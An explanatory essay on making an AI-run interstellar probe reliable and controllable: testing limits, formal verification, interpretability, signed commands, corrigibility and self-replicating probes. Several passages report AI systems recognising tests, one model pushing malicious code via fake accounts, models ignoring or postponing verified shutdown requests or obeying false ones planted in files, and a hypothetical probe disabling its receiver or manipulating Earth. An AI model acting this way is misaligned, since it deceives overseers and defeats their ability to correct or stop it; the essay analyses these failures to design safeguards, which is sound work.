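A ten-year test of 30,000 copies would show only how they behave while young. If the failure rate rises in proportion to age, as it might for parts that wear out, ten years without a failure would still be compatible with a 63 per cent chance of failure over 1,000 years. Simulated copies also share their simulator's mistakes. If the simulator leaves out a kind of dust that sticks to lenses, none of the 30,000 copies will encounter it.

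Engineers can make some parts age faster by heating them. For wear caused by chemical reactions, the standard formula for the speed-up is:

speed-up = exp[ (*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂) ]

Here *E* is the energy the reaction needs to start, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 1,500 times as fast as one at 20°C, so eight months in an oven equal about 1,000 years of normal aging. If *E* is actually 0.5 electronvolts, the same eight months equal only about 125 years.

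Heating parts also reveals little about damage from other causes, such as joints that crack in extreme cold. A radiation source can deliver a thousand years' dose within days, but some transistors suffer more damage when the same dose arrives slowly. These methods also can't reproduce conditions that the builders don't know about.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Builders would need far less testing if they had good reason to think the software contained no serious faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability *p* that this is so:

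P(no failure) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × P(no failure, given a fault)

If *p* is 0.9, the chance of no software failure is at least 90 per cent however long the mission lasts, and testing without a failure raises it further. Even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty program would fail, about 3,500 simulated years without a failure would bring the predicted risk of one over the next 1,000 years below 1 per cent. The 3,500 is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 300,000, because it comes from a prediction that relies on the 0.9, while the 300,000 comes from a bound that relies only on the test. If the builders are wrong about the 0.9, the 90 per cent and the predicted risk will be wrong too.

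Formal verification is one way to justify such confidence. Engineers state a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and describe the program and its computer in a mathematical model. They then prove that the property follows from the model, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks every step. Because the checker rejects invalid steps, AI can do much of the work of finding the proof.

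The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, under assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly, and about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors must be right. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code, because it begins only after the kernel has loaded. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions "do not apply". An interstellar probe would depend on these assumptions when its main computer started up after four centuries of cosmic rays.

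Newer proofs cover more of the machine. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a small operating-system kernel called xv6, including its start-up code and its recovery from power cuts. The work took 102 days with Claude's help. They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor, where a flaw can undermine a valid proof. Their theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require it to output anything, so a probe that never transmitted again could satisfy a theorem of that kind.

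Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with a partner, Theorem. Many libraries come with fuzz harnesses, short programs that try to crash them by feeding them random data. The project turned each harness into a theorem stating that the harness never crashes. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library before writing the proof.

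According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the 239 resulting proofs show that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled harness finishes normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed internal check. This holds for a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor under Linux, as long as the mathematical models of the processor and Linux are accurate. The proofs do not cover other programs that use the same library.

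Lim and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a file, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it, and a proof that the harness never crashes would be correct. But a program that opens a 64-byte file and requests 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end. On a probe, image software with the same flaw could process the first part of every picture and fail on the second. Lim and colleagues have written broader harnesses for 29 libraries, meant to cover every permitted order of calls, and published them as challenges because they are harder to prove.

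### Proving that a probe keeps its purpose

The builders would learn almost nothing about the software's goals from a proof that it cannot crash. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the model's goals depend on its parameters. Engineers might prove that this code never crashes whatever the parameters are, but the proof would apply equally to a model that protects a moon with life on it and to one that contaminates it.

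A proof that the model keeps its purpose would require a statement of that purpose as precise as "never writes outside its own memory". A rule against contaminating a living ocean would require defining a living ocean in terms of camera pixels and other sensor readings, and modeling a moon that nobody has explored. The October proofs do not address whether the model keeps its purpose.

Builders could more easily prove how a small program placed between the model and the engine would behave. Such a program might block any burn that would bring the probe within 100 kilometres of the moon's surface. Engineers could prove that it does so for every command the model might issue, even if the model's goals had drifted. The proof would assume that the program had the probe's correct position. If the navigation software overestimated the probe's altitude by 150 kilometres, the program could allow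 a burn that led to a crash.

### Reading goals from a model's internals

Builders can't prove what a model's goals are, so they might look for them inside the model. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. They scored each description by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original.

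Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs of this belief on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate trial, AI investigators examined a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims, and those with the new tool did better than those without it.

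However, a description can score well and still be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on versions trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A version whose training started from implausible descriptions rebuilt the activations nearly as accurately as usual, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two copies can evidently pass information to each other in words that don't mean what they appear to mean.

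This is far from a complete list of a model's goals, and the leading teams no longer make full understanding their main aim. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains the Anthropic team's move towards catching hidden misbehaviour and tracing its causes. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

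For a probe, the method would be most useful as a warning. If a description mentioned deceiving Earth, engineers could investigate before launch, but the absence of such descriptions would not show that the model was safe. Carrying the tool on board would take another 1,000 gigabytes, because it needs two 500-gigabyte copies of the model, one to write the descriptions and one to check them.

### When software recognises a test

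A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a real mission. It may also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested.

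Suppose a probe's software recognises 26 per cent of its 300 rehearsals as tests and behaves well in those whatever its goals are. Only the other 222 are useful evidence, so the upper bound on the risk rises from 1 per cent to about 1.35 per cent. That would be tolerable if the recognised rehearsals were a random selection. But if they include every rehearsal involving a moon with life, the builders have learned nothing about how the software would treat such a moon.

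Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model classifies its situation as a simulation. This is especially important for a probe trained on hundreds of invented planets, because it might mistake the real planet for another simulation and land on it. Builders should therefore look for software that acts the same way whether it classifies a planet as real or simulated, and should reject any version that takes more risks when it predicts that nobody can be hurt.

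### A staged programme of trials

Builders could combine these kinds of evidence by testing the probe in steadily more realistic places:

| Stage | What it could rule out | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more in sealed chambers on Earth, without help | Early wear, faults the probe cannot repair, drift in rehearsed situations | Slow wear, full cosmic radiation, real surprises |
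| Missions to unexplored bodies in the outer solar system | Flaws that appear only in flight, poor judgement in a real unfamiliar place | Centuries of ageing, planets unlike any here |
| A fast flyby of a nearby star | Basic errors in crossing interstellar space and working on arrival | Braking, long stays, decisions about landing |

Staff outside the sealed probes might be tempted to help, so they would need strict rules. If engineers replaced a jammed valve after six years, they would have shown only that the probe could work alone for six years. Other computers could run the 300 software rehearsals at the same time.

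The second stage matters because flight can expose flaws that ground tests miss, as it did with Deep Space 1's timing error. Engineers could send a probe to an icy body beyond Neptune that no spacecraft has visited, let it plan the exploration, and withhold any help for 8.5 years, as if it were at Proxima. They would receive its reports within hours or days, so they could judge each decision and step in early to prevent serious harm. The probe would be exploring a real place, although its software might still work out that people were watching.

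If missions in the outer solar system made 300 difficult decisions without a serious mistake, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be about 1 per cent per decision at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the decisions were independent and representative. A later mission with 20 such decisions could still have an 18 per cent chance of at least one serious mistake. Showing that this chance was below 1 per cent would take thousands of decisions without a serious mistake, so builders would do better to design missions that need fewer irreversible decisions.

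A fast flyby is a sensible first mission to a star because it can't land on anything and the craft is cheap enough to lose. Its data would reach Earth about 25 years after launch. One success would be weak evidence that the design is reliable, since a design with only a 6 per cent chance of success could still work on its first attempt. The flyby's measurements of things like dust and radiation along the way would be more valuable, because builders could add them to their simulations before sending a probe that stops.

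By then the builders would probably also have better software, but it would not have been through the earlier trials. With enough computers, they could repeat the 300 rehearsals in six months. Repeating the years in sealed chambers and the missions beyond Neptune would take much longer, so they would have to choose between the older, longer-tested system and the more capable new one.

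## Commands, updates and shutdown across light-years

Builders who launch the older, longer-tested system can still radio it the newer software, new orders or a command to stop. Each message will be based on information that is years old, and the probe will have to work out whether the sender was authorized to send it.

### Earth as a slow controller

Earth can correct an error only if the error grows slowly enough for a report to travel home and an answer to travel back. If an error doubles every *D* years on a probe *d* light-years away, then between the report and the answer it grows by a factor of:

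2^(2*d*/*D*)

A probe might report two faults, each at 1 per cent of the size that would cripple it. One is a gyroscope error that doubles every 50 years, and the other is a software fault whose memory use doubles every year.

| Fault | Size when the answer reaches Proxima (8.5 years) | Size when the answer reaches 100 light-years (200 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope error | 1.1% | 16% |
| Memory fault | 100% after 6.6 years, so too late | 100% after 6.6 years, so too late |

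At both distances, engineers could correct the gyroscope error but not the memory fault. At 100 light-years, they could correct the gyroscope only if the probe reported the error early. If the probe detected the error only at 10 per cent, it would have 166 years left, and the correction would arrive 34 years too late.

Engineers who act on delayed reports can also overcorrect. Suppose an instrument is one degree too cold, and they send an order to warm it by one degree every year until a report shows the problem is fixed. If the probe were at Proxima, they would send nine orders before seeing the effect of the first, and the instrument would end up eight degrees too warm. At 100 light-years, they would send 200. An order to hold the instrument at 20 degrees avoids this, because repeating it changes nothing. Orders should also carry conditions, such as "lower the orbit only if 50 kilograms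 of fuel remain", since the engineers cannot know how much fuel the probe will have when the order arrives.

### Installing an update

Receiving new software could be slow. At 100 bits per second, the rate at which the small flyby probe sent its images home, a 500-gigabyte language model would take about 1,270 years to transmit. Earth could use a much more powerful transmitter than a probe could, and at a million bits per second the same model would take 46 days.

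The probe then authenticates the update by checking that it came from an authorised sender and that nobody altered it on the way. It also checks that the update's serial number is higher than that of the last update it accepted. This stops the probe from accepting a genuine old command that somebody has recorded and sent again.

Next, the probe runs the new software on a spare computer. It feeds the old and new versions the same recorded sensor data and simulated faults, and looks for differences that the update was not meant to cause. If the new version passes, the probe installs it in separate memory, leaving the old version intact. A small independent computer starts a timer and restores the old version unless the new one passes further checks in time.

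The most important of these checks is whether the probe can still receive and verify another update. In November 1982, engineers sent new battery-charging software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. It overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and they never regained contact. Engineers can often confirm by radio that an update has worked, but for a probe at Proxima this would take 8.5 years, so the timer would have to depend on tests the probe can run itself.

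Suppose that one update in 20 contains a serious fault, and that the spare computer catches 90 per cent of these. If Earth sends an update every 8.5 years, the probe has a 45 per cent chance of a disaster within 1,000 years. If rolling back rescues it from 90 per cent of the remaining faults, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. But rolling back offers no protection if a thief sends an update that works as intended.

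### Keys that have to last for centuries

A digital signature is the usual defence against thieves and forgers. The builders create two linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that the probe carries. A program combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and the probe uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. Changing even one bit of the message makes the check fail. Anyone who captured the probe would find only the public key, and working out the private key from it should be too hard for any computer.

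Nobody has proved that forging a digital signature is too hard, and confidence in a signature scheme can fall quickly. In July 2026 researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack on HAWK, a scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack significantly weakens HAWK but affects no system in current use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack can recover the keys of a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, which lets the attacker sign any message. A probe that relied on a scheme broken in this way would accept forged commands.

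On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which schemes were affected. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so years of use had not shown that the schemes were sound. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Even so, they moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

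A probe would have to receive by radio any new scheme for authenticating commands and check it with the old scheme, which might already have failed. Since all radio signals travel at the same speed, builders who discovered the weakness first and transmitted the new scheme at once would stay ahead of any forger. If a forger discovered it first, a false command could reach the probe before the real one and lock the builders out.

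The builders could reduce this risk by requiring each command to carry signatures from several schemes based on unrelated mathematics. They could also store the same list of secret random numbers on Earth and on the probe, and use up part of it to authenticate each command. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter described such a method in 1981. Its security does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. However, somebody on Earth would have to keep the list secret for centuries, and anyone who captured the probe could read its copy.

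Theft needs a different defence, which combines multiple signatures with regular key replacement. If a private key has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the chance over a 424-year flight is 35 per cent. If the probe requires signatures from any three of five independent key holders, thieves still have a 23 per cent chance of collecting three keys during the flight. Replacing all five keys every ten years, and cancelling the old ones, reduces that chance to about 0.04 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but losing one key would then lock everyone out.

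### Whose orders should the probe follow?

A valid signature shows that a command was signed with the correct key, but not that the signer was entitled to use it. A probe that left for Proxima at 0.01*c* in 1602, the year the Dutch East India Company was founded, would arrive in 2026. The company was rich and well organised enough to seem a sensible owner of one. It closed at the end of 1799, and few people today would want a machine to carry out its orders, which might have included seizing land and enforcing a trade monopoly.

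States do not reliably last longer. Forethought notes that the Aztec empire survived for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and that rebellion, changes of leader and new technology have also destabilised governments. An institution might split too. If two successor agencies each held two keys, a three-of-five rule would stop either from commanding the probe without the fifth key holder.

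The builders' descendants might have good reasons to change the mission. They might have learned that microbes deserve more protection, for example, or that an instrument is dangerous. They might also want to use the probe as a weapon. The builders cannot tell before launch which kind of change will come, and each policy they could choose guards against a different kind of divergence:

| Policy | What it prevents | What it allows |
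|---|---|---|
| Accept every valid command | A lasting gap between the probe and whoever now holds the keys; uncorrected mistakes in the original orders | Takeover by thieves or usurpers; loss of the original purpose |
| Accept no commands after launch | Takeover by radio; changes of purpose by later generations | Gaps in the orders, goal drift from learning, and orders that nobody still supports |
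| Accept commands, except on protected clauses | Removal of the few limits the builders cared about most | Takeover of everything else; permanent mistakes in the clauses themselves |
| Stop at an expiry date unless Earth renews the mission | Endless pursuit of abandoned orders | Any divergence before that date; loss of a mission that people still want |

A probe that refuses all commands stays faithful only to its written instructions, and nobody can correct a gap in them or a mistake in how the probe interprets them. If the probe instead accepts every valid command, any unscrupulous future owner could misuse it.

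Forethought suggests that an institution might be stable against all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A probe could approximate this with a few protected clauses, all limiting harm to others, while the rest of its mission specification stayed open to amendment. The probe could not observe a vote on Earth and could only check the signatures on messages it received, so its builders would have to give the signing keys to bodies they expected to remain accountable.

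Delay can be useful when a command changes the probe's goals. The probe could send the command back to Earth and wait for a second approval, a round trip of 8.5 years from Proxima. During that time, key holders who had not signed the command could object. The wait would hardly matter on a mission of thousands of years, but commands for ordinary repairs should not need a second approval.

An expiry date could shut down a probe that people still want to use. If the mission must be renewed once a century, and war or neglect has a 5 per cent chance of preventing each renewal, the probe has a 40 per cent chance of expiring within 1,000 years. It would be better if a missed renewal removed only the probe's permission to do anything irreversible, so that it could keep observing until somebody contacted it.

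### Why a probe might resist a stop order

All these policies assume that the probe will carry out the commands it accepts. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let authorised people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions. A corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to correct it, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair safety measures that break or at least report the damage, and must preserve people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other machines.

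A simple scoring rule can easily violate these conditions. Suppose a probe gets 100 points for finishing its survey and 20 for obeying a stop order, and estimates a 50% chance that an order will come. Its expected score is 60. If it can disable its receiver and lose only 10 points by doing so, its expected score rises to 90, so it has a reason to do it. Raising the reward for stopping to 150 points creates the opposite problem. The probe's expected score is then 125 if it does nothing, but 140 if it gives up 10 points to frighten people on Earth into sending the order.

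Soares and colleagues examined a possible solution based on work by Stuart Armstrong. It adds a correction, *f*, to the score for stopping, *U*_S, so that the probe always expects the same total whether or not the order comes:

*f* = E(*U*_N, if no order comes) − E(*U*_S, if an order comes)

Here *U*_N is the score for the normal mission and E means the expected value. The probe then has nothing to gain by using resources to block an order or to provoke one. But it also has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds will obey stop orders. If a stop receiver adds a gram to a lander and the survey would go slightly better without that gram, the probe will leave the receiver out. This defect would be far more serious in a probe that builds copies of itself. A later section considers limits on copying.

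The correction also makes the probe plan as if no stop order will ever come. Suppose its survey is equally likely to earn 10 points or nothing, for an average of 5. The probe could arrange to send Earth an alarming report whenever the survey fails, so that Earth orders it to stop. The survey would then succeed in every case without a stop order, so the probe would value the plan at 10 points. Soares and colleagues found no scoring rule that met all their requirements.

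Shutting down is hard to define for a machine in the middle of a job. A stop order that arrives during a braking burn should not cut off the engine, because the probe would fly past the star. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the requirement to shut down depend on circumstances for a similar reason. The builders would therefore have to specify a safe end state for each phase of the mission, such as a stable orbit with the engine locked.

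### Asking people whose information is years old

A probe that is unsure what its builders want has a reason to accept their decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot tries to do what the person wants but does not know exactly what that is.

For example, a probe might consider sampling the dark patch discussed earlier. It estimates that the sample is equally likely to be worth 10 points or -6 points to its builders, depending on how they feel about disturbing something that may be alive. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 points, and switching off has a value of 0. If the probe asks first, the builders will allow the sampling only if it is worth 10 points to them, so asking has an expected value of 5 points.

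The advantage of asking shrinks if the builders make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 5 − 8*e*, which is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 37.5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not let a toddler riding alone switch it off.

Old information can make an answer wrong, just as bad judgement can. Suppose that each year the patch has a 2 per cent chance of changing in a way that reverses the right answer. At Proxima, an answer based on a report sent 8.5 years earlier would be wrong 14 per cent of the time, so asking would still be worth 3.8 points. At 100 light-years, the answer would be wrong almost half the time, and asking would be worth only 1 point. By this reasoning, the nearer probe should ask and the more distant one should act alone, even if waiting did no harm.

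The probe could avoid much of this problem by asking its builders how much they would mind disturbing a living patch, instead of asking for a yes or no about the sample. Changes on the planet could make a yes or no out of date before it arrives. The probe could apply an explanation of the builders' wishes to whatever it finds when the answer arrives, as long as those wishes haven't changed.

Certainty would also weaken a probe's reason to defer to Earth. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the person wants. After decades of studying its builders' records, a probe might become almost certain of what they want and see no benefit in asking. That certainty would be misplaced, because people on Earth may have changed their minds since the probe left. A probe designed to allow for this possibility would have a continuing reason to listen.

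In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues study cases in which the person and the machine each know something the other does not. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete a user's files, but only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. Code for 1.0 does little harm on 2.0, but code for 2.0 crashes 1.0. If the assistant always asks before running code, and the user has to answer without seeing it, the average score is 1 point. If the assistant runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code, the average is 1.75. They also found that giving the person more information can make the best policy less deferential.

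A distant probe and its builders would be in a similar position, since the probe would know the planet and the builders would know their own current wishes. The example suggests that the probe should act alone when the worst outcome is mild and ask when it could be disastrous. In the model, however, asking has no drawbacks and both sides want the same outcome. A probe whose goals had drifted could do the same calculation and confidently overrule Earth. The builders should therefore let the probe use such calculations to decide when to ask for advice, but not whether to obey a verified stop order.

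Researchers have continued to look for goals that would produce that behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of scoring functions and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber's game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the original off-switch result holds only if the machine is already trying to serve a person's wishes, and proposes a method for modifying any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates.

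### How current models respond to stop requests

Tests on existing models show why both signatures and obedience matter. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of programming work and gave seven models a tool for checking the sender's signature. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest single failure rate, at 11.7 per cent. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

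Without the signature tool, most of the models ignored far more requests. On one set of tasks, the share that Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored rose from zero to 23 per cent. The researchers also hid false stop requests in files the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, whereas Fable 5 stopped for one. A probe that could not reliably check signatures would likewise have to risk either ignoring its builders' commands or obeying false ones from anyone with a transmitter.

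Thorstad warns against reading too much into tests of this kind. In one experiment he discusses, three of 13 models kept working in at least 88 per cent of trials after learning that a shutdown was coming. When other researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance, and none of the models was doing anything that could cause serious harm.

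Even rare disobedience is a serious problem in an interstellar probe. An engineer on Earth can repeat a request within seconds, but the builders of a probe at Proxima would wait 8.5 years to learn that it had ignored them. It would be safer to have a separate, simple computer verify stop orders and lock the engine itself once the probe was in a safe state, so that the main model would not decide whether to comply.

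### When a faster probe gets there first

The people sending commands may also send another spacecraft. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated how long travellers should wait for faster ships before setting out. If a trip takes τ₀ years with today's technology, and achievable speed doubles every *h* years, leaving after *t* years gives a total time to arrival of:

*t* + τ₀ / 2^(*t*/*h*)

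Centauri Dreams describes an example of a flight to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. If speeds double every century, a craft that leaves after 300 years arrives 1,800 years from now. The earliest possible arrival is about 780 years from now, after a wait of about 640 years and a flight of 144. A craft that leaves later than that also arrives later. At the best time to leave, the flight always takes about 1.44 times as long as speeds take to double.

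Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years between 1804 and 2015. At that rate, waiting stops being useful once the trip takes less than about 22 years. He does not claim that the trend will continue. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) is more pessimistic, arguing that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner with more modern equipment. Kennedy replies, in effect, that growth may slow, and those who waited will then have lost time for nothing.

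Builders who launch a slow probe should therefore expect a faster one to overtake it. Suppose a craft leaves for Proxima at 0.01*c*, a trip of 424 years, and another leaves a century later at 0.1*c*, a trip of 42 years. The newer craft passes the older one 111 years after the first launch, 1.1 light-years from the Sun, and arrives in year 142. The older craft arrives 282 years later. If speeds had been doubling every 30 years, which gives the same tenfold increase in a century, the builders of the older craft should have waited 99 years, according to Kennedy's formula.

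Earth could prepare the older probe for this meeting. When the newer craft leaves, the older one is one light-year away, so a message with new keys and revised orders would reach it in about a year. The orders might be to study a different planet, or to save fuel and fly past.

If the newer craft is still working when the older one arrives, it can answer questions in seconds or minutes instead of 8.5 years. It may also have different orders. Suppose the older probe has a protected clause against disturbing anything that may be alive, and the newer craft asks it to help drill into the dark patch. The older probe should first check the request for valid signatures, as it would a command from Earth. The newer craft has no authority just because it is newer or was built by people, since it might belong to a rival of the original builders.

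If the signatures are not valid, the older probe should keep out of the way, ask Earth and wait in a safe orbit. If they are valid and the request does not fall under a protected clause, it should follow the newer orders. The drilling request does fall under one, so the older probe should refuse to help and report the conflict to Earth, but it should not try to stop the newer craft by force. The newer craft may have data from 282 years of observations showing that the patch is a mineral, in which case the clause no longer applies. The builders could allow for this by stating in the clause what evidence would settle the question, so that the older probe could check the measurements and change its answer.

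The older probe would still be useful even if the newer one had finished its survey. It would carry an independent copy of the original mission specification, which people could compare with what the newer craft was doing. A difference might mean that the newer craft had drifted from the specification, or that people on Earth had changed its orders on purpose. To tell which, they would need the signed record of every command it had accepted.

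## Copying errors in probes that build more probes

A probe built by another probe could depart from its mission specification because of a copying error, even if it never accepted a bad command. If that probe then built others, the error could pass to every later generation.

### A description, a copier and a constructor

A machine that builds itself from plans seems to face a paradox. The plans have to describe the whole machine, including the plans, which must then contain a smaller description of themselves, and so on without end. In the 1940s von Neumann avoided this by using the plans in two different ways. His machine has three main parts:

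- A description, which is a coded list of instructions for building everything in the machine except the description.
- A constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies.
- A copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it.

The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor and copier. The copier then duplicates the description symbol by symbol, and the machine attaches the duplicate to the new body. Living cells similarly use DNA as instructions for making proteins and also copy it when they divide.

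Von Neumann worked out one version of a self-copying machine on a grid of squares, each of which changes its state according to the states of its neighbours. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes it as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working version, with slightly different rules. Their version takes about 63 billion steps to copy itself.

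This shows that the logic works, but the squares of a grid are perfect parts that don't have to be made. Von Neumann also described a machine that assembles physical parts, and Freitas points out that it needs a well-supplied stockroom. An interstellar probe would have to make its own parts.

### Freitas's seed factory

Freitas designed a probe that would build more probes. It would weigh 10.7 million tons at launch, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and would brake into orbit around a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. It would then land a 443-ton package called SEED on the moon, containing nine kinds of robot for jobs such as mining, refining metal and assembling parts.

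SEED would spend 500 years building more machines like its own. Its mass in tons after *t* years would be:

*M*(*t*) = 443 × e^(6.66*t*/500)

SEED's mass doubles every 52 years and reaches about 346,000 tons after 500 years. Its robots then rearrange this mass into a factory, which builds one new probe in another 500 years. Freitas calculated that SEED would need 390,000 years to build the probe without growing first.

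He planned for errors both in the blueprint and in what the robots make. SEED carries six copies of the blueprint, each about 9 trillion bits long. The computers read two copies at once and read a third if the two differ. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon in case of a disaster at the factory. Robots called Verifiers check samples of the other robots' output for impurities, flaws and wrong dimensions.

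Freitas gave the Verifiers much less attention than the blueprint. His estimate of their mass, 391 tons, is simply 1 per cent of the repair robots' mass. He also expected a factory building one probe after another to stop eventually because of "irreversible errors and defects". He thought that with good checking it might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes.

### What a new probe inherits

In von Neumann's scheme, an error in the description passes to every descendant, because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. An error in the parent's body is not passed on, because the constructor builds the next machine from the description. Real factories lack this protection. A lathe uses its own screw to move the cutting tool when it cuts a new one, so if its own screw is slightly too coarse, the new screw will be too. A new probe therefore inherits the precision of its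 parent's machines as well as the description.

Let *e* be the size of an error in one generation's tools, *a* the share of it that passes to the next generation, and *b* the new error that each round of building adds:

*e*(next) = *a* × *e* + *b*

Suppose that *b* is one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, and that the first probe's tools are perfect:

| Share of the error passed on (*a*) | Error after 10 generations | Error after 45 generations |
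|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 micrometres | 2 micrometres |
| 1 | 10 micrometres | 45 micrometres |
| 1.1 | 16 micrometres | 719 micrometres |

If *a* is below 1, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*) and the line can continue indefinitely, provided the machines tolerate an error of that size. If *a* is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until the copies can no longer reproduce, which is called an error catastrophe.

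Biologists found the same division in models of living cells. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, contain proteins that other ribosomes made. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate levels off over successive generations, but below a critical accuracy their errors keep increasing until the cell can no longer make proteins. Cells normally operate above that threshold.

### Kowald's model of a failing line

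Axel Kowald, who studied ageing at Newcastle University, applied this idea to probes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes that each generation keeps a fixed share *q* of its parent's ability to function. After *n* generations, the remaining ability *S* is:

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

Worse machines also take longer to build the next probe. If copying becomes impossible when *S* falls to *S*_d, the building time *T* is:

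*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so each copy loses 5 per cent of its parent's function. He sets *S*_d at 0.1 and *k* at 425, so the first copy takes 500 years.

| Generation | Remaining function | Time to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 years |
| 10 | 60% | 850 years |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 years |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 years |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 years |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 years |
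| 45 | 9.9% | copying impossible |

Setting *q*ⁿ equal to *S*_d gives the limit, *n* = ln 0.1 / ln 0.95, or about 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, the probes spread no farther than about 225 light-years. At 0.01*c* they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000 years.

Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5 per cent loss is an assumption rather than a measurement. The result depends heavily on it:

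| Function lost per generation | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 light-years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light-years |

With a loss of 0.01 per cent, probes could cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years before failing. By Kowald's formula, the crossing would take less than 70 million years, which is short compared with the Galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years.

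### Would builders accept the decay?

Kowald grants that a probe could be accurate enough for its errors to level off, as a cell's do, but his model leaves out this possibility, so every line of probes with *q* below 1 eventually fails. He defends the omission by arguing that nobody would pay for the extra accuracy.

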